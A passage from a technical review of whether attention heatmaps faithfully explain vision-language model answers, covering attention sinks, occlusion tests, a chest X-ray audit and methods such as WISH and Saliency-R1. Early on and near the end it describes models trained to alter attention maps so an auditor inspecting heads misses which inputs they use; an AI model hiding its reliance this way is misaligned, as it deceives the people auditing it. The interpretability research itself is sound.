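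The effect of altering attention weights also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments in which Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights in several kinds of model. When the input was a single text to classify, attention worked like a gate and altering it had little effect. In self-attention networks, and in tasks with a second text such as translation, altering the weights seriously damaged performance. A VLM answering a question about an image resembles these cases more than single-text classification. It also chooses each token from tens of thousands, so very different weights are less likely to produce the same output than in a two-way choice. Still, if scrambling the weights damaged a VLM's performance, that would show only that the model needs them, not that a particular heatmap highlights what the answer depends on.

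The type of attention may also matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) used most of Jain and Wallace's datasets to measure how much each vector revealed about the model's output. Additive attention, an older formula that Jain and Wallace mainly used, ranked the vectors better than scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use. However, the dot-product version tested for classification had no query from another token, so this is weak evidence about VLMs.

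Pruthi and colleagues' BERT results transfer most directly to vision-language models, because BERT is also a transformer with many heads. They also penalised the largest weight that any head gave to the forbidden words, in case an auditor inspected the heads one by one, and BERT's accuracy barely changed. The same penalty could be applied to attention on image tokens, and there is no obvious reason it would fail.

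However, the broader claim is usually the one repeated. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that attention weights "can be redistributed without significantly changing the output". This was often true for the text classifiers of 2019, but it needs to be tested separately in VLMs.

### An argument against attention maps for multimodal models

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, applies the objection to multimodal models. "Attention reflects alignment, not causal influence," he writes, and masking a region with high attention might not change a model's prediction. He adds that work on language models by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter has shown that attention can be manipulated without changing predictions.

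This support is weaker than it looks because both papers tested small classifiers, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote theirs to dispute Jain and Wallace's conclusion. Agarwal also reports no attention experiment of his own. A highly attended region might not matter to the output, which is a good reason to test a map but doesn't show that attention maps generally fail.

His better argument doesn't depend on those papers. He imagines a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap highlights the lungs and a text map highlights "cough", so the model seems to have used both, when it may have ignored the X-ray. To find out, Agarwal proposes replacing one input with a neutral one, such as a blank image, and measuring the change in the output, $\Delta f$. He then requires the change in the explanation, $\Delta E$, to satisfy

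$$\Delta E \ge \alpha\,\Delta f - \beta$$

for some constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$. This is meant to catch explanations that overstate or understate the role of an input, but as written it cannot catch overstatement. If the model ignores the X-ray, $\Delta f$ is 0, and the condition holds however much the heatmap changes. It can't reliably catch understatement either. When the output is a probability, $\Delta f$ is at most 1, so setting both constants to 1 lets every explanation pass. The condition would need constants fixed in advance and an upper limit on $\Delta E$.

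Blanking out the X-ray is still a good test of whether the model used it, and it requires no attention map, but it doesn't show which part of the X-ray mattered. Finding that out requires hiding particular regions, and attention maps sometimes identify the ones that matter. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions that a model's visual component attended to most cut accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for random regions.

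## High attention on irrelevant image patches

The brightest patches on an attention map are often bits of wall or sky that are irrelevant to the question. Many are attention sinks, which stay bright whatever the question is. Researchers disagree about why these patches become sinks and whether the model takes any information from them.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues build on two findings from 2023. Xiao and colleagues found that language models give very large attention weights to tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, line breaks and the marker that opens the text. These tokens can take up weight that a head does not need to put elsewhere. Darcet and colleagues found that vision encoders do something similar with a few background patches, whose vectors are unusually long. When they added spare tokens, called registers, to the encoder's input, the registers took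 over this role and the attention maps became cleaner.

### The same patches for every word

Kang and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps for different words about the same image. Some irrelevant patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Looking for the cause in the patches' vectors, the researchers found that these irrelevant patches had huge values in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, while patches that matched the word did not. The beginning-of-sequence token also has huge values in these two dimensions.

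These sink dimensions come from the language model. LLaMA-2, which LLaVA-1.5-7B is built on, has the same pair, and models built on other language models have different ones (458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, for example). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the huge values appear at layer 2 and persist to the last layer.

To detect sinks automatically, the researchers compare a token's largest value in the sink dimensions with the typical size of all its $D$ values:

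$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \left| \frac{x[d]}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}} \right|$$

A token is a sink if $\phi(x) \ge 20$. If all the values in its vector had the same size, $\phi$ would be 1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, where $D$ is 4,096, a single dimension accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length when a token is at the threshold. The $\phi$ scores of high-attention patches in 100 test questions fell into two clearly separate groups.

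Kang and colleagues add that sinks are mostly in the background, but so are most patches. The background contained 90.5% of the sinks and 82.9% of all patches in one set of photographs, and 93.7% and 90.5% in another. Whether a patch is in the background is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a sink.

They then masked the sinks, so that text tokens could no longer attend to them, and tested the model on yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains. Performance hardly changed, whereas masking the same number of random patches lowered it significantly. This fits their finding that sinks add little to the text tokens' residual streams.

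The comparison isn't perfectly matched, as the researchers acknowledge. They drew new random patches at every layer, whereas the sinks stay much the same, so the random condition disturbed many more patches in total. The masking also didn't stop later image tokens from attending to the sinks and passing on what they received. And answering a yes/no question about an object may not require whatever information a sink holds.

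### Redistributing the attention

If the attention on sinks is wasted, moving it elsewhere might improve the model's output. Kang and colleagues tested this with a method that needs no training. It selects heads that put at least 20% of their attention weight on the image and most of that on patches other than sinks. In those heads, it takes 60% of the weight on every sink and divides it among the other image patches in proportion to their existing weights.

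Suppose a selected head gives 0.4 to the opening marker, 0.1 to a sink patch, 0.2 to a bird, 0.2 to the remaining patches together, and 0.1 to the question. The method takes 0.24 from the marker and 0.06 from the sink patch. The bird's weight and the total for the remaining patches each rise from 0.2 to 0.35.

All six models tested improved on every benchmark, though often only slightly. On three sets of questions about images, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 50.0 to 53.7 (VizWiz), from 62.0 to 63.5 (GQA) and from 78.5 to 78.6 (VQAv2). The share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 64.5 to 64.7 on GQA. Choosing the right heads was essential, because redistributing the attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer at all.

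These gains are weaker evidence about sink patches than they seem. The method also takes weight from text sinks, and in the example four fifths of the freed weight came from the opening marker. The results suggest that LLaVA can benefit from more attention to ordinary patches, but that could be true even if the sink patches were useful.

*Seeing Clearly by Layer Two (2024)* recommends more concentrated attention in the first two layers. Across several models, outputs with fewer attention sinks in those layers were more likely to contain hallucinations. This finding is a correlation and covers only the earliest layers, but it is a reason not to treat every sink as a defect.

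### Do sinks carry information about the image?

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that some sinks carry information. They studied patches whose vectors are already unusually long when they leave the vision encoder, typically three to five per image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each of these encoder sinks received on average 1.13% of the attention from the answer's tokens, compared with 1.27% for each sink that forms inside the language model and 0.15% for each ordinary patch.

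Inside the language model, encoder sinks have their large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263. Kang and colleagues' test checks only dimensions 1415 and 2533, so it would normally miss them. Their masking result is therefore weak evidence about encoder sinks. Their redistribution method would tend to increase the attention on encoder sinks, because it treats them as ordinary patches and divides the freed attention in proportion to existing weights.

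Luo and colleagues examined what encoder sinks contain by passing image tokens through the language model without letting any token attend to them, then reading off the words the model predicted from each. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the words predicted from the sinks mostly named the main object, while those predicted from other patches did so much less often. They also ran the model with only the sinks as visual input, and then with only the other patches. With the sinks alone, the model did well on questions about the overall content of simple images. Removing the sinks improved its performance on questions about details in complex images.

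Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. They averaged each image's encoder sinks into one vector and compared these averages across 1,000 images. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, so they concluded that encoder sinks are nearly identical for every image and carry no meaningful information about it. They also deleted sinks from the language model's input:

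| Sinks deleted in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| Language-model sinks | 52.7 |
| Encoder sinks | 52.8 |
| Both | 52.8 |

The similarity argument is weaker than the high cosine similarity makes it seem, because a large shared component can hide small differences that the model can use. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet a model could use the second entry to distinguish a cat from a dog.

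The deletion result is harder to dismiss, but it measures something different from Luo and colleagues' test with sinks alone. A few tokens can hold enough information to answer simple questions, yet deleting them doesn't lower accuracy if the other 570 or so hold the same information. Gains on questions about details could also offset losses on questions about the whole scene, leaving the benchmark average unchanged.

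Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, tested directly what information sinks carry. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B computer-generated scenes of simple objects and trained linear classifiers to read the objects' number, size, colour and shape from the token vectors. Both kinds of sink gave better results than ordinary patches, especially for counting and in the early and middle layers. No classifier could read these properties from sinks whose vectors were the same for every image. However, the comparison used only five random patches per image, and a larger group might have done as well.

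Choi and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily use the information a classifier can read. They therefore changed how much attention sinks and ordinary patches received by scaling each group's keys up or down, one layer at a time. Sinks helped with tasks that depend on the whole scene and could hurt performance on tasks that need fine detail, which agrees with Luo and colleagues. Encoder sinks therefore probably contain a rough summary of the image, but the evidence that a model needs this summary for ordinary questions is much weaker.

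### Attention borrowed from a text token

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, asked what makes an image token a sink. They studied ten newer models on questions about small objects in large photographs, where human-drawn boxes mark the relevant object. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the image's share were spread evenly across its patches.

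At the layer where sinks were strongest, seven of the models directed between a quarter and four fifths of their image attention to sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four patches out of 3,300 received 66% of the image attention. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24% respectively. The language model therefore seems to largely determine whether such strong sinks form. This doesn't rule out Luo and colleagues' encoder sinks, which received only about seven times as much attention as an ordinary patch and would usually fall far below the cut-off.

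The explanation that Zhang and colleagues give concerns keys. Every language model they tested has a text sink, usually the first token, whose key matches nearly every query. An image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction. To measure this, they subtract the average image key $\bar{k}$ from the patch's key $k_j$ and from the text sink's key $k_t$, and take the cosine between the results:

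$$c_j = \frac{u \cdot s}{|u|\,|s|}, \qquad u = k_j - \bar{k}, \quad s = k_t - \bar{k}$$

In all seven models with strong sinks, this measure ranked a sink above a non-sink at least 99% of the time. The length of the residual-stream vector, which is closer to Kang and colleagues' approach, identified sinks in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral-12B but failed in Google's Gemma-4. Key length identified sinks only when shorter keys were ranked higher. In several models the sinks had the shortest keys, which contradicts the usual account that sinks attract attention because their keys are long.

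They confirmed the cause by intervening in four models. Giving eight random patches the text sink's key raised those patches' share of the image attention from almost nothing to at least 91%. To remove sinks, they set the part of each sink's key that lies along the text sink's direction to the median for all image keys and left the rest of the key unchanged. The table gives the results for complete edits of this kind, in percent, with the attention figures averaged over layers.

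| Model | Attention on the text sink | Brightest patch inside the object's box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 |

The freed attention went back to the text sink, and the object received no more than before. The object's patches became the brightest only because the sinks were no longer brighter. The models gave the same answer as before to at least 94% of the questions. We would expect this if sinks contribute almost nothing to the attention output, and even at the layer where they contributed most, they supplied only 3% to 16% of its length.

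Zhang and colleagues agree with Kang and colleagues that these sinks contribute little, but they disagree about whether moving the attention elsewhere helps. When Zhang and colleagues moved it to the other patches in Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed flat. Results were similar in InternVL3.5-8B. This was not an exact replication, since they moved attention only from image sinks and only while the model processed the prompt. Kang and colleagues also moved attention from text sinks and continued while the model generated its answer. Either difference, or the use of newer models, could explain why accuracy did not improve.

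Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, tokens can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, and a large image puts the text sink out of reach. Image sinks take its place, but they have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of those layers' attention output. Trying to remove them from the 12B version changed 15% of its answers. Shrinking the image so that the whole prompt was within reach raised the share of the question's attention that went to the text before the image, in these layers, from almost none to between 37% and 49%.

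### Which bright patches to distrust

The simplest way to check whether a bright patch is a sink is to redraw the map for an unrelated question. Zhang and colleagues replaced each question with a generic prompt and found largely the same sinks in the late layers. A patch that stays equally bright may be a sink, but it may also show the only prominent object in the picture. Checking its sink dimensions or its key can help distinguish these cases. Sink dimensions differ between language models, and checking them misses encoder sinks. The key test needs a suitable threshold; in two small models, Zhang and colleagues' threshold also caught ordinary patches, and editing those patches lowered accuracy by three and seven points.

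High attention alone is not enough to identify irrelevant patches. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, deleting from the map every patch with more than 100 times the attention it would get under an even split recovered less than half of the key edit's improvement. In the three models with weak or no sinks, 25% to 86% of the deleted patches were on the object itself.

The patches an attention map highlights also depend on the layer. In the model that *SAGE (2026)* examines, early and final layers highlight nearly the same patches for three different prompts, while the patches highlighted in the middle layers change with the prompt. Plots that show only the total attention on the image can be similarly misleading. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) found that attention to video rose sharply at layer 31 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that takes video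 and sound, because of attention sinks. When they stopped the last token from attending to the video from that layer onwards, accuracy stayed at 42.24%.

Removing sinks can make an attention map more useful. Zhang and colleagues used maps to choose a region of the image, enlarged it, and showed it to the model again when the model became uncertain. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points using maps with the sinks removed and 2.9 points using raw maps. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged region contained the object 90% of the time with the cleaned map and 22% with the raw one.

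A map that locates the object better may not explain the original answer more faithfully. Removing a patch that contributes almost nothing corrects one error, but the rest of the map still shows only attention weights, and the model may have answered from the wording of the question. Redistributing attention also changes the model, so the tidier map describes the altered version. In Gemma-4, hiding the sinks would make a map look better but would remove from it the patches that supply most of the attention output in those layers.

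## Whether maps show the image regions an answer depends on

An attention map that highlights the right object doesn't show that the answer depended on that object, even with attention sinks removed. To test this, researchers hide the highlighted part of the image and ask the question again. If the answer depended on that part, it should change.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with those a map marks brightest, and tracks the model's output. An insertion test starts with a blurred or blank image and restores the parts in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should deteriorate early in the deletion test and recover early in the insertion test.

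Wahba and colleagues measure the change in the log-probability of the words that the map is meant to explain:

$$\delta(I_b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \log \frac{p(y_i \mid I, y_{<i})}{p(y_i \mid I_b, y_{<i})}$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $I_b$ is the image with a fraction $b$ of it replaced, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions of the words $y_i$. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 with the full photograph and 0.2 with the tenth that is brightest on the map replaced, $\delta$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The score is the area under the curve of $\delta$ for fractions from 0 to 0.9. A larger area is better for deletion, and a smaller one for insertion.

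Another option is to count changed answers. *AnswerMap* (2026) divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, greys out the eight cells that a map ranks highest, and reports how often a correct answer changes. This rate needs a control, because hiding any eighth of an image changes some answers. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, greying out eight random cells changed 8.2% of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers. The rate was 3.3% when the random cells avoided every region highlighted by the maps under test, so some of the changes in the first control probably came from covering relevant text by chance.

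Hiding a region may leave the answer unchanged even if the model had relied on that region. If a photograph shows three red birds, for example, hiding one leaves enough evidence for "red". The answer may also stay the same because the question needs little visual detail. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens lowered scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark only very slightly. On questions like those, even a perfect map would do poorly in a deletion test.

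### Images unlike any in training

A changed answer is also ambiguous. A photograph with grey squares in it is unlike the model's training images, so the change may come from the squares themselves rather than from the loss of the evidence they cover.

The insertion scores in *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this is a real problem. The scores measure the likelihood of the model's original response on a scale where a blank image gets 0 and the full image gets 100. On one dataset, restoring the most important 5% of pixels to a blank canvas gave negative scores for all seven maps compared, from −2.7 to −11.8, which means the response was less likely with these pixels than with none. The scattered fragments probably misled the model, since missing evidence can't explain a lower score than that of a blank image, which contains even less evidence.

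Researchers commonly use two safeguards. They compare the result with that of altering a random region of the same size, which also makes the image look strange, and they repeat the test with a different fill. In *AnswerMap*, blurring the highlighted cells instead of greying them out hardly changed the results. For attention maps, 18.8% of answers changed with grey and 19.3% with blur.

Neither safeguard is complete, because a grey square over a face may disrupt the model more than one over the sky for reasons unrelated to the question. Training the model on images with holes would make them familiar, but the results would then apply to the retrained model rather than the original.

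### Sharp attention and correct answers

People often trust an answer more when the attention map has one tight bright spot. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this trust is justified for LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention in each layer over heads and answer tokens, then measured how concentrated it was by the entropy of the weights over the image patches and by the number of separate bright areas beyond the first (0 means a single spot).

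The 3,090 test items were 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is present, 1,000 counting questions, 1,000 questions about spatial relations and 90 open-ended questions. The correlation with a correct answer was 0.001 for the number of extra bright areas (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

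These results are compatible because the correlation compares different questions, whereas masking compares the same questions with and without the masked patches. Suppose a model has sharp attention on 60 questions and gets 42 right, and diffuse attention on 40 questions and gets 28 right. It is right 70% of the time in both groups, so sharpness doesn't predict correctness. If masking the most-attended patches then cuts accuracy to 60% in both groups, sharpness still doesn't predict correctness. The model needs information from those patches, but it takes that information whether it goes on to answer correctly or not.

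The near-zero correlation is also a narrow finding, because neither measure accounts for whether the bright area is on the right object. A single attention sink in the corner counts as perfect focus. A good map for a counting question may have several bright areas. Averaging over heads can also hide the few that locate the object.

To address the averaging problem, Mann and colleagues selected heads by their direct contribution to the output. Attention features from these heads still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness in PaliGemma and less than 1% in the other two models. A classifier trained on the attention in all 32 layers did better, with an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used a single hidden state reached 0.956. Attention therefore contains some information about whether the answer is right, but the signal is weak and doesn't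 appear as a compact region on a heatmap.

A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often focus on the relevant evidence even when the answer is wrong. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention maps pick out the correct region but the text gives the object a wrong attribute. It interprets these as rationalisation, in which the model produces a plausible account that overrides what it attended to. A simpler possibility is that the model used the right patches but misread them, and the attention map would look the same in both cases.

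Hiding a random 30% of an image would also reduce accuracy somewhat, so the drops of 8.2 and 11.3 points in the masking experiment do not by themselves show that the attended patches mattered more than others.

A month later, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the same correlations and masking results. Its nine authors include all seven from the earlier paper, and it uses the same 3,090 items, so the two papers are one body of evidence. The title also overstates the results. A map's sharpness barely predicts whether an answer is right, but the map can still faithfully show what a wrong answer depended on.

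### An audit of chest X-ray models

A heatmap can persuade a doctor to accept a finding. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited the heatmaps of VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. They tested MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. They argue that a heatmap is faithful only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the regions that change the answer when hidden.

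The first test compared attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 X-rays. The original MedGemma's attention covered the radiologists' boxes less (0.037) than boxes shifted to the side (0.042), random boxes of similar size (0.048) or random boxes far away (0.052). Results were similar for the fine-tuned versions and for attention from other layers.

The next test used precise outlines on 643 X-rays and several kinds of map, including rollout and gradient-weighted attention. No VLM map had more than 22% of its total weight inside the radiologist's outline, and rollout did no better than chance.

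Both tests measure agreement with radiologists, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. The last test addresses faithfulness. For the MedGemma models, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each of the image's 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell:

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{occluded}}$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the model scores its answer above the alternatives, and $r$ and $c$ are the patch's row and column. They then computed the rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights.

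| Model | Correlation between attention and effect |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in five layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma-4B, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and hiding any patch had almost no effect on it. Its positive result therefore reflects only slight agreement between its attention and these tiny effects, and doesn't show that its attention maps identify the image regions its answers depend on.

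The safest reading is that attention was nearly unrelated to the effect of hiding a patch. The negative correlations are too weak to show that attention avoids the important patches, and on a second set of X-rays, all three MedGemma versions had slightly positive correlations, between 0.053 and 0.061.

Some of the mismatch may also come from the reference, which is the effect of hiding one patch at a time. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared other methods with the size of this effect, ignoring its direction. Integrated gradients, an established method, had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 in the MedGemma models. RISE, which hides many random parts of the image at once, had a correlation close to zero. Hiding one patch in 256 removes very little, and Neo and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5 showed that neighbouring image tokens can hold enough information to make up for missing ones.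 A patch can therefore belong to an important region but have little effect when hidden alone.

Plausibility and faithfulness can differ widely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 19.8% of the attention map's weight fell inside the radiologists' boxes, but only 3.1% of the measured effect did. A radiologist would therefore find the attention map more plausible than the map of what changed the answer.

To show that the tests could be passed, the audit included two older image classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, trained specifically on chest X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan state that both passed all three tests, but they report results only for the outline test on both and an insertion test on DenseNet121. In the outline test, both classifiers' maps beat shuffled maps by a statistically significant margin on every measure.

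However, the classifiers differed less from the VLMs than this suggests. One classifier's map had 20.9% of its weight inside the outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best VLM map. The brightest point of that classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, 12.5 points more often than with shuffled maps. For one MedGemma version's gradient-weighted map, the figure was 39.7%, which was 17.1 points more often than with shuffled maps. In the insertion test, DenseNet121 beat a random order by 0.024, and the VLMs differed from a random order by up to 0.024. The audit gives good reason not to treat these VLMs' heatmaps as evidence of what drove a diagnosis, but it gives no good reason to assume that a classifier's heatmap is much better.

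A model can also depend on the correct region when its attention can't be inspected. CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist, doesn't expose its attention between image and text, so the researchers hid the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the boxed region changed the answer's margin by 0.568 more than hiding the random one when both were filled with grey, and by 0.692 more when both were blurred. The blur result shows that the effect wasn't just due to the model mistaking a grey square for diseased lung. On the other dataset, the difference was only 0.038 and could have been due to chance.

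### WISH: choosing heads by their effect

If attention weights are a poor guide to which image regions matter, methods can instead estimate how much each region matters and map that. Two recent methods do this for single words in the output. TAM (token activation map) takes each image token's vector after the last layer and uses the model's output matrix to calculate how strongly the vector points towards the word. It then subtracts interference from earlier words and filters out isolated bright patches. DEX-AR uses the gradients of the attention weights in every layer, and gives more influence to heads whose gradients are larger for the image than for the text.

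Wahba and colleagues argue that TAM can miss information that is clear only in earlier layers, and that DEX-AR's weighting doesn't measure how much a head contributes to the word. Their method, WISH, starts from an intervention that blocks one head's attention to image tokens and measures how far the word's score falls. To get a score at the head's layer, they use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the last token's vector as if the network ended at that layer.

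Blocking every head separately for every word would take too long, so WISH estimates the result from gradients. The score of a head is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j \in R_+} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R_+} A_j}, \qquad \bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k$$

$A_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, and $G_j$ is the gradient, the rate at which the word's score rises as that weight grows. $\bar{G}$ is the attention-weighted average gradient over all tokens, including text. $R_+$ is the set of image tokens whose gradient is above this average. Subtracting $\bar{G}$ accounts for blocked attention moving to other tokens, which may also support the word. The denominator accounts for how much the remaining weights grow so that they sum to 1 again.

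For example, a head gives an attention weight of 0.5 to a patch on a bird, 0.2 to a patch of sky and 0.3 to a text token. Their gradients for the word "bird" are 4, −1 and 1, so the weighted average $\bar{G}$ is 2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.1. Only the bird patch has a gradient above the average, and the head's score is 0.5 × (4 − 2.1) / 0.5 = 1.9. Removing the bird patch raises the weights on the sky and the text to 0.4 and 0.6. If the gradients also hold for large changes, the average falls from 2.1 to −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, and this drop of 1.9 equals the head's score.

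The gradient-based estimate works well here, although gradients can be a poor guide to large changes. In each of six models, the median rank correlation between estimated and measured drops in the score at the head's own layer was at least 0.999. This agreement does not extend to the model's final output.

WISH then sorts the heads by score and keeps those above the point where the curve flattens. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left 71 of 1,024 heads. The method draws a map of the positive gradients for each remaining head and applies the median filter described earlier. It then combines the maps by taking a median at each patch that gives higher-ranked heads more weight. Because the map shows gradients, a sink that receives a lot of attention but has no effect on the word stays dark.

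To test the choice of heads, Wahba and colleagues blocked all the selected heads from attending to the image and measured the word's final probability. In captions of photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, the log-probability of object words fell by 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model, which is equivalent to cutting the probability by 19% to 59%. On the COCO dataset, the equivalent cut was 41% to 83%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

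Heads chosen by DEX-AR's criterion had about two thirds of the effect of heads chosen by WISH. Heads chosen for their total attention to the image, or for how much of their attention fell inside a human-drawn outline of the object, had at most 37% of WISH's effect. A head that attends to the right object can therefore affect the word much less than a head whose heatmap looks less convincing. The comparison somewhat favours WISH, because WISH chooses heads by estimating the effect of nearly the same intervention that the test uses.

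Hiding parts of the image is a more independent test. The table gives the deletion scores for object words on PASCAL VOC, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Raw attention | DEX-AR | TAM | WISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| BakLLaVA | 2.63 | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.99 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.32 |
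| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 1.51 | 1.69 | 1.51 | 1.98 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.91 |

WISH scored better than both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons, which covered deletion and insertion on four datasets. Its advantage was largest for words in captions that the models had written freely, and smallest when the word was a single class name for a photograph with one main object. In that case, DEX-AR had better deletion scores than WISH on three of the six models.

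WISH's maps for function words such as "a" and "on" can highlight the object named next. In "a horse", for example, the map for "a" highlights the horse. Hiding the region highlighted for a function word lowered the probability of that word. It also lowered the probability of the noun that followed, and by more than hiding the regions for other function words in the caption did. The model seems to use the image region showing the horse before naming it. TAM's evaluation treats bright regions for function words as errors, which seems reasonable if grammar alone determines these words, but some of those regions may be correct.

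### Adding up direct contributions

Gong and colleagues wanted a map cheap enough to compute during training. They start from attention weights but add the parts of the calculation that a raw attention map leaves out. For each image token $p$, they compute how much it directly raises the score of the next word:

$$c_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \alpha^{l,h}_{p}\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\, x_p^{l-1} E$$

$\alpha_p^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to the token, and $x_p^{l-1}$ is the token's vector before that layer. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn this vector into what the head adds to the residual stream, and $E$ turns the result into word scores. This is close to value-weighted attention, but it counts only the part of each contribution that favours the chosen word. The map drops negative values, so it doesn't show patches that lower the word's score.

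They compared it with other maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table gives the likelihood of the original caption after deleting the brightest pixels. A blank image scores 0 and the full image scores 100, and lower scores are better.

| Map | 5% deleted | 15% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 79.3 | 73.3 |
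| Saliency-R1 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 |

Deleting the top 5% of pixels by the Saliency-R1 map did more damage than deleting the top 15% by raw attention. In the insertion test on the same captions, Saliency-R1 and TAM both scored 45.2 with 30% of pixels restored, compared with 38.4 for rollout and 16.0 for raw attention. TAM was therefore as good as Saliency-R1 at finding pixels that are enough to restore the caption, although it was no better than raw attention at finding pixels whose removal does damage.

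The formula leaves out indirect routes. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which these routes were minor, but in Yuan and colleagues' example from Qwen3-VL, much of the key patch's influence went through them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that maps based on gradients or on hiding parts of the image may be more faithful than their own.

They then trained models to produce better maps. The reward was the share of the map's weight that fell inside a human-drawn box around the relevant region. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this share rose from 19.3% to 30.1% after fine-tuning and training with the reward. Across nine benchmarks, the trained model scored 1.5% higher than one trained without that reward, so the reward probably improved how the model uses images.

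But maps that agree more closely with human boxes are more plausible without necessarily showing which regions the answer depends on. Pruthi and colleagues' text models learned to change their attention maps while still using the same words, and rewarding the map could have a similar effect here. The deletion scores above can't rule this out, because they were measured on the 3B model before this training.

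### Questions about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* ignores the model's internals altogether. It cuts the image into eight horizontal strips and eight vertical ones, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The probability of "yes" is that strip's score. The value of the cell where row $i$ crosses column $j$ is the product of the two scores:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

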